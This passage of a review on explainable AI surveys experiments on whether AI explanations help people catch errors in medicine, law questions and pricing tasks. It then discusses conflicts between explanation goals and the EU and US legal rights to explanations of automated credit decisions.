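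In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, so someone who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped.

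The second experiment compared groups of 20 students who saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. These results do not firmly support showing probabilities, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055) and the comparison mixed two AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities.

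The third experiment, with 80 students, had a very different result. ChatGPT-5 answered ten law school questions, again getting six right. One group read ChatGPT-5's explanations, and another read expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
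| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and they were more accurate than the other groups by a statistically significant margin. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which persuasion alone can't explain. The evidence on corrections is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for corrections and accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

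The contrast probably arises because a law school question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can check whether a premise in the explanation appears in the passage. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when people can use it to verify an answer. Checking a description of rotating shapes takes more work, because the reader has to turn the words back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful for the law questions, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. But the tasks differed in both AI system and material, so the experiments can't show what caused the contrast.

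Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The participants were science and engineering students working on ten difficult questions. Lawyers checking a contract, for example, might do better or worse.

### Agreement that proves nothing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people an AI system's separate assessments of photographs and technical specifications helps them decide when to follow the system. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each listing three times, from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from everything together.

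Some people saw only the overall verdict, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also read written explanations. The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. People therefore couldn't use agreement between the assessments to judge whether to trust the verdict.

People treated agreement between the assessments as a reason to follow the AI. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict didn't change their decisions. Overall, separate assessments led people to follow correct advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%).

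Written explanations raised accuracy by about three points, a small gain that just met the criterion Mishra and colleagues had set in advance. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice about as often either way (37.7% and 40.0%). The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The group with both separate assessments and explanations was the most accurate, at 66.9%, and the group with neither scored 61.8%. Always following the AI would have given a score of 75%, so agreeing with it more often was enough to raise people's scores.

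### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The most favourable evidence from medicine comes from an explanation designed for specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that names a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marks where it appears in the picture. The system learned these features from pictures annotated by dermatologists. Naming the feature serves conceptualisation as well as justification, since the doctor doesn't have to guess what a highlighted patch means.

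Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles with the AI's prediction alone, then again with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant and amounts to a little less than half a picture out of 16. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

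Chanda and colleagues had earlier found no significant gain from explanations of this kind. Their system displayed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones, while the new one showed only its highest-confidence explanation. A short explanation that is likely to be correct may be more useful than a complete one.

The explanations always came in the second phase, when the dermatologists had already seen every picture once, so differences between the phases may not be due to the explanations alone. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the studies they cite concern radiology. Even doctors who remembered none of the pictures may have become used to the task by the second phase. A group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much repetition alone affected the results.

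Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists looked harder at cases where they disagreed with the system, whether or not they had an explanation. Without explanations, their eyes stopped at about 20 places per picture when they disagreed and 14 when they agreed. With explanations, these numbers rose to about 23 and 17. The dermatologists also agreed with the system slightly more often in the second phase, on 658 of the 753 recorded diagnoses, up from 644, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

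In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 optometrists to decide which patients to refer for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with a specialist AI, which was right 80% of the time. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve their results, and post-hoc explanations made them follow more of its wrong recommendations.

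Professional training therefore does not guarantee that someone can use an explanation. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also followed biased predictions. Dermatologists routinely diagnose skin cancer and can check whether a feature named in an explanation is present. A clinician working outside her specialty may be closer to a well-informed patient.

Reviews of medical studies can be more favourable to explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that explicitly assessed the effect of explanations on decisions, and classes 23 of them as positive. But this count doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and Haag's pooled estimate of the gain over AI advice alone was very small. Only six studies assessed safety, of which two were positive and two negative.

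### Time and the clinic

Reading an explanation also takes time. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) is a study of ophthalmologists that treats efficiency as an outcome alongside diagnostic accuracy. The time needed depends on the form of the explanation. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists looked at about three more places per picture when they had explanations, for about a third of a second each, so a short label and a marked area added roughly a second. Most people take about 15 seconds to read a 60-word paragraph.

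AI assistance can lengthen consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, consultations lasted an average of 364 seconds with an AI assistant and 329 without one. At that rate, a doctor with 25 appointments a day would spend about 15 more minutes on them. The study compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how much of the extra time comes from explanations.

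There is much less evidence from everyday clinical work than from experiments like these. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI that interprets medical images at the point of care, and 15 didn't mention explanations at all. Two showed explanations to clinicians, but none of the 20 tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

The difference matters because the doctors in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues had only a picture. In a clinic they could touch the mole, look at the patient's other moles and ask whether this one has changed. If the patient says it has doubled in size since spring, the doctor has a better reason to remove it than an AI could find in a single photograph.

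## When the goals conflict, and which of them the law protects

A single explanation of a diagnosis will rarely suit the patient with the changing mole, her doctor and the company that sold the hospital its classifier. The patient wants to know whether to worry, and the doctor wants something she can check in the next minute. The company wants both of them to trust the product, but doesn't want to show competitors how to copy it.

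### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

One apparent conflict is between telling people everything and telling them something they can use. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied it with a music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They distinguished an explanation's *soundness* ("nothing but the truth"), which is how accurately each part describes the system, from its *completeness* ("the whole truth"), which is how much of the system it covers. Both belong to transparency, so an explanation can be sound in this sense even if the reasons it reports are bad.

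The program found listeners whose tastes were similar to a person's, picked artists they played, and used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the person would like. Kulesza and colleagues made some explanations less sound by describing a much simpler model, in the extreme case a single tree that used one feature, such as loudness. They made others less complete by leaving out the overview of the process and showing fewer of the similar listeners. Seventeen people with no background in computer science received up to eight songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had chosen each song.

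| Explanations | Understanding of the program | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Very sound, very complete | Three of the four best scores | Most trust in the explanations |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest scores | Effort seemed less worthwhile |
| Very sound, less complete | Among the lowest scores | Effort seemed less worthwhile |
| Less sound, very complete | Second-best average | Effort seemed most worthwhile, but the three lowest trust ratings |

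The fullest explanations worked best, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Detail seemed to cause trouble mainly when people had no overview to fit it into. People who saw the accurate account of the trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person versus 3.3).

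The paper suggests that the detailed sheets drew attention away from the overview, because the two groups given very sound explanations looked at the overview only about half as often as the group given the simplest account of the trees. But one of those two groups never received the overview, which could explain the whole difference.

With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive. The participants had up to two hours, and a researcher questioned them after every song. Someone who opens a refusal letter after work has less time and nobody to ask. A complete account can be usable, depending on how much time the reader has.

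People may not believe that a list of the information a program uses is complete, even when it is. Every participant had a sheet listing everything the program used, but each at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

### Reasons to accept and reasons to check

Justification can conflict with the needs of someone who has to catch mistakes. Suppose the bank adopts a new model that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 30%. It puts one applicant's risk at 31% and another's at 60%. A language model could write the same persuasive paragraph about heavy debts for both. A loan officer who has time to check only a few files needs to know that the first refusal was a close call. Adding the 31% figure to the paragraph would help her but make the refusal look less justified, so a bank that wants few complaints has a motive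 to leave the figure out.

The bank can also choose among true explanations. The refused applicant's neighbour, whose score was −0.25, would have got a loan with any one of three changes: a debt of one sixth instead of a quarter, an income of 0.625 instead of 0.5, or a value of −0.25 instead of −0.5 for years at address. If the bank mentions only the debt, he will probably try to pay some of it off. If it mentions the address, he may complain that a recent move is no evidence of whether he will repay. Both explanations are faithful, but only the one about his address gives him grounds to challenge the formula.

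The bank can also have a good reason for secrecy. If it published its exact rules, applicants could pay off their debts the day before the bank checked them and borrow again the day after. The formula would then predict repayment less well, which would hurt honest applicants too. Still, the bank could tell the neighbour that his address counted against him without helping people cheat.

### Choosing an explanation by its purpose

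If no explanation serves every purpose, a designer needs a way to choose one. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) proposes asking what should be explained (the *topic*), to whom (the *stakeholder*), why (the *goal*) and how (the *instrument*). The answers to the first three questions determine which instruments are suitable.

The argument rests on the principle that, when an aim concerns what someone believes or understands, a person rationally ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that aim. Explanations change what people believe or understand, so the principle applies to them. A designer should therefore start from the aim, work out what the person has to know to achieve it, and then look for an instrument that would supply that knowledge. The more precisely the designer describes the aim, the fewer instruments will fit, though there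 will usually be more than one.

The same person can need two different explanations, so knowing the audience isn't enough to decide which to give. Buchholz gives the example of a loan applicant interested in machine learning, who might ask both why the bank refused her and how its system works internally.

A counterfactual explanation may help an applicant contest a refusal but be a poor guide to getting a loan next time, because it ignores how changing one factor can affect others. The refused applicant would reach the cutoff with an income of 1.75 if nothing else changed. But if she has to move to another city for the better-paid job, her value for years at address might fall to −1. Her score would then be 3.5 − 3 − 1 = −0.5, and the bank would refuse her again.

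The table applies the account to four people with an interest in the bank's original formula.

| Stakeholder | Topic | Goal | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her refusal | To contest it | The inputs used, what they mean, her values, and which changes would have reversed the decision |
| Loan officer | One recommendation | To decide whether to follow it | How close the score was to the cutoff, and which facts in the file she can check |
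| Developer | The formula's behaviour over many cases | To find and fix faults | The full formula, its errors, and tests on altered inputs |
| Regulator | Outcomes for groups of applicants | To find unlawful discrimination | Approval and repayment rates by group, and which inputs produce the gaps |

The regulator's figures would hardly help the applicant work out what happened in her own case, and her letter would be of little use to the regulator.

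The principle requires an instrument to further the aim, but it doesn't settle how to choose between one that helps a little and takes little effort and another that helps more but takes an hour to read. Nor does it settle whose goal should count when the bank and the applicant want different things. Buchholz notes an argument by Bordt and colleagues that the relation between the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it also matters. The neighbour's case supports this, because the bank picks the explanation and he needs it.

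A more basic objection is that people often don't know their goal in advance. Buchholz holds that we can judge whether an instrument is suitable only if someone has first specified the aim in enough detail. But the refused applicant may start by asking only why she didn't get a loan. When she learns that her recent move counted against her, she begins to wonder whether the bank penalises immigrants. She now wants to know about a pattern across many decisions, and she couldn't have named this goal earlier because she thought of it only after getting the first explanation.

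A defender of the account can reply that the designer should ask the four questions again whenever the user's purpose changes. That works when a system or a clerk can take follow-up questions, but less well for a printed letter, because someone must decide what to include before knowing what the reader will want. The designer could adopt a broad goal, such as helping people find out what to ask next, but so many explanations would serve that goal that the account would offer little guidance.

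Legislators have the same problem, because they must decide what every applicant will receive before any of them asks. In 2022, Buchholz complained that the EU's data protection law and the draft of its AI Act required transparency without specifying exactly what people should learn. Courts and legislators have since made some of these choices.

### The right to contest an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give her view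 and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions one only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak.

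Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation didn't fit the decision.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

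The Court of Justice started from the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form that is concise and easy to understand, even if its system is complicated. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

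The words "actually applied" require faithfulness. A letter about the refused applicant's missed car-loan payments would fail the Court's test, because the formula doesn't use those payments. The ruling therefore protects transparency in a form that helps someone contest a decision. It also supplies much of the detail about aims that Buchholz found missing.

The CJEU also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the neighbour's case shows how a company could abuse it by mentioning only his debt. But the Court said people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. On a careful reading, the bank would therefore have to tell him about the address too.

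The expert's list was meant to let the woman check that the explanation was faithful. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This division of work is sensible because an authority can test a formula that would mean little to most applicants, but it protects people only if the authority has the time and skill to do so.

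Under the ruling, the right to information about the "logic involved" means the bank has to say that debt counts heavily, but it doesn't have to justify its formula with evidence that heavy debts predict default. The ruling also gives applicants little help in checking for bias. Article 22 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in these decisions, but a proxy like the address may escape notice. The neighbour can learn that his address counted, but not how often the bank refuses other people from his ethnic group.

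Article 22 can also apply when a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result. But the decision may fall outside Article 22 if an officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

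### The AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those remaining cases. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it can cover decisions in which a person takes part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

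Under the article, the refused applicant could learn that the formula produced a score of −2.5, that the officer normally follows such scores, and that her debts were the main consideration. The article therefore provides transparency about how people and the system reached the decision together, but it doesn't clearly require an account of how the system calculated its score. The "main elements of the decision" might include the officer's own reasons, which would give the applicant some justification and something to contest, but the article doesn't require those reasons to be good.

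The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

Its starting date is also somewhat unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply generally. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment kept the general date but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That list includes systems that assess people's credit.

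The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies as of December 2026. But the regulation does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the text doesn't make clear whether an applicant can already use the right. One reading is that they can, because Annex III lists credit assessment. Another is that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't yet apply to any system.

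The postponed rules also include the duty of suppliers of high-risk systems to give their customers the information they need to interpret the output. If the right already applies, a bank could therefore have to explain its decisions to applicants for more than a year before its supplier has to provide the information needed to do so.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. The exceptions are the Act's outright bans, which apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities, which have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, so a bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged might never have to give applicants this explanation.

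The AI Act leaves most checking for bias to authorities. Its amended Article 77 lets bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights obtain documentation about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. This fits the means-end account better than asking applicants to look for discrimination in their own letters. But the requirement to prepare detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems has been postponed, so these bodies may have little documentation to examine before December 2027.

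### The reasons in an American refusal notice

US law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Unlike the two EU provisions, this duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

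The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so the notices provide limited transparency. They explicitly don't have to justify the decision. The lender must name a factor that lowered the score even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and it need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

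It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so the choice of reasons matters. A lender using a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

These methods can give different answers. Compared with all applicants, the neighbour lost 0.75 points for debt and 0.5 for his address, so debt ranks first. But if people who only just passed lost an average of 0.5 points for debt and gained 0.5 for their address, he is 0.25 points behind them on debt and 1 point behind on address, so address ranks first. The bank can list both reasons when there are three inputs, but with a hundred, the choice of method could determine whether he hears about his address at all.

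The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so lenders must give specific reasons even if the CFPB withdraws this guidance.

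Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants how to improve their credit, which are the goals of bias verification and learning. A list of factors helps only a little with either. A lender that has to name its reasons may hesitate to use an improper one, and an applicant may spot a mistake in her file and ask for a correction. But an applicant whose notice lists "length of residence" doesn't learn how long he would have to stay, or whether the lender refuses recent immigrants more often than other people who would repay.
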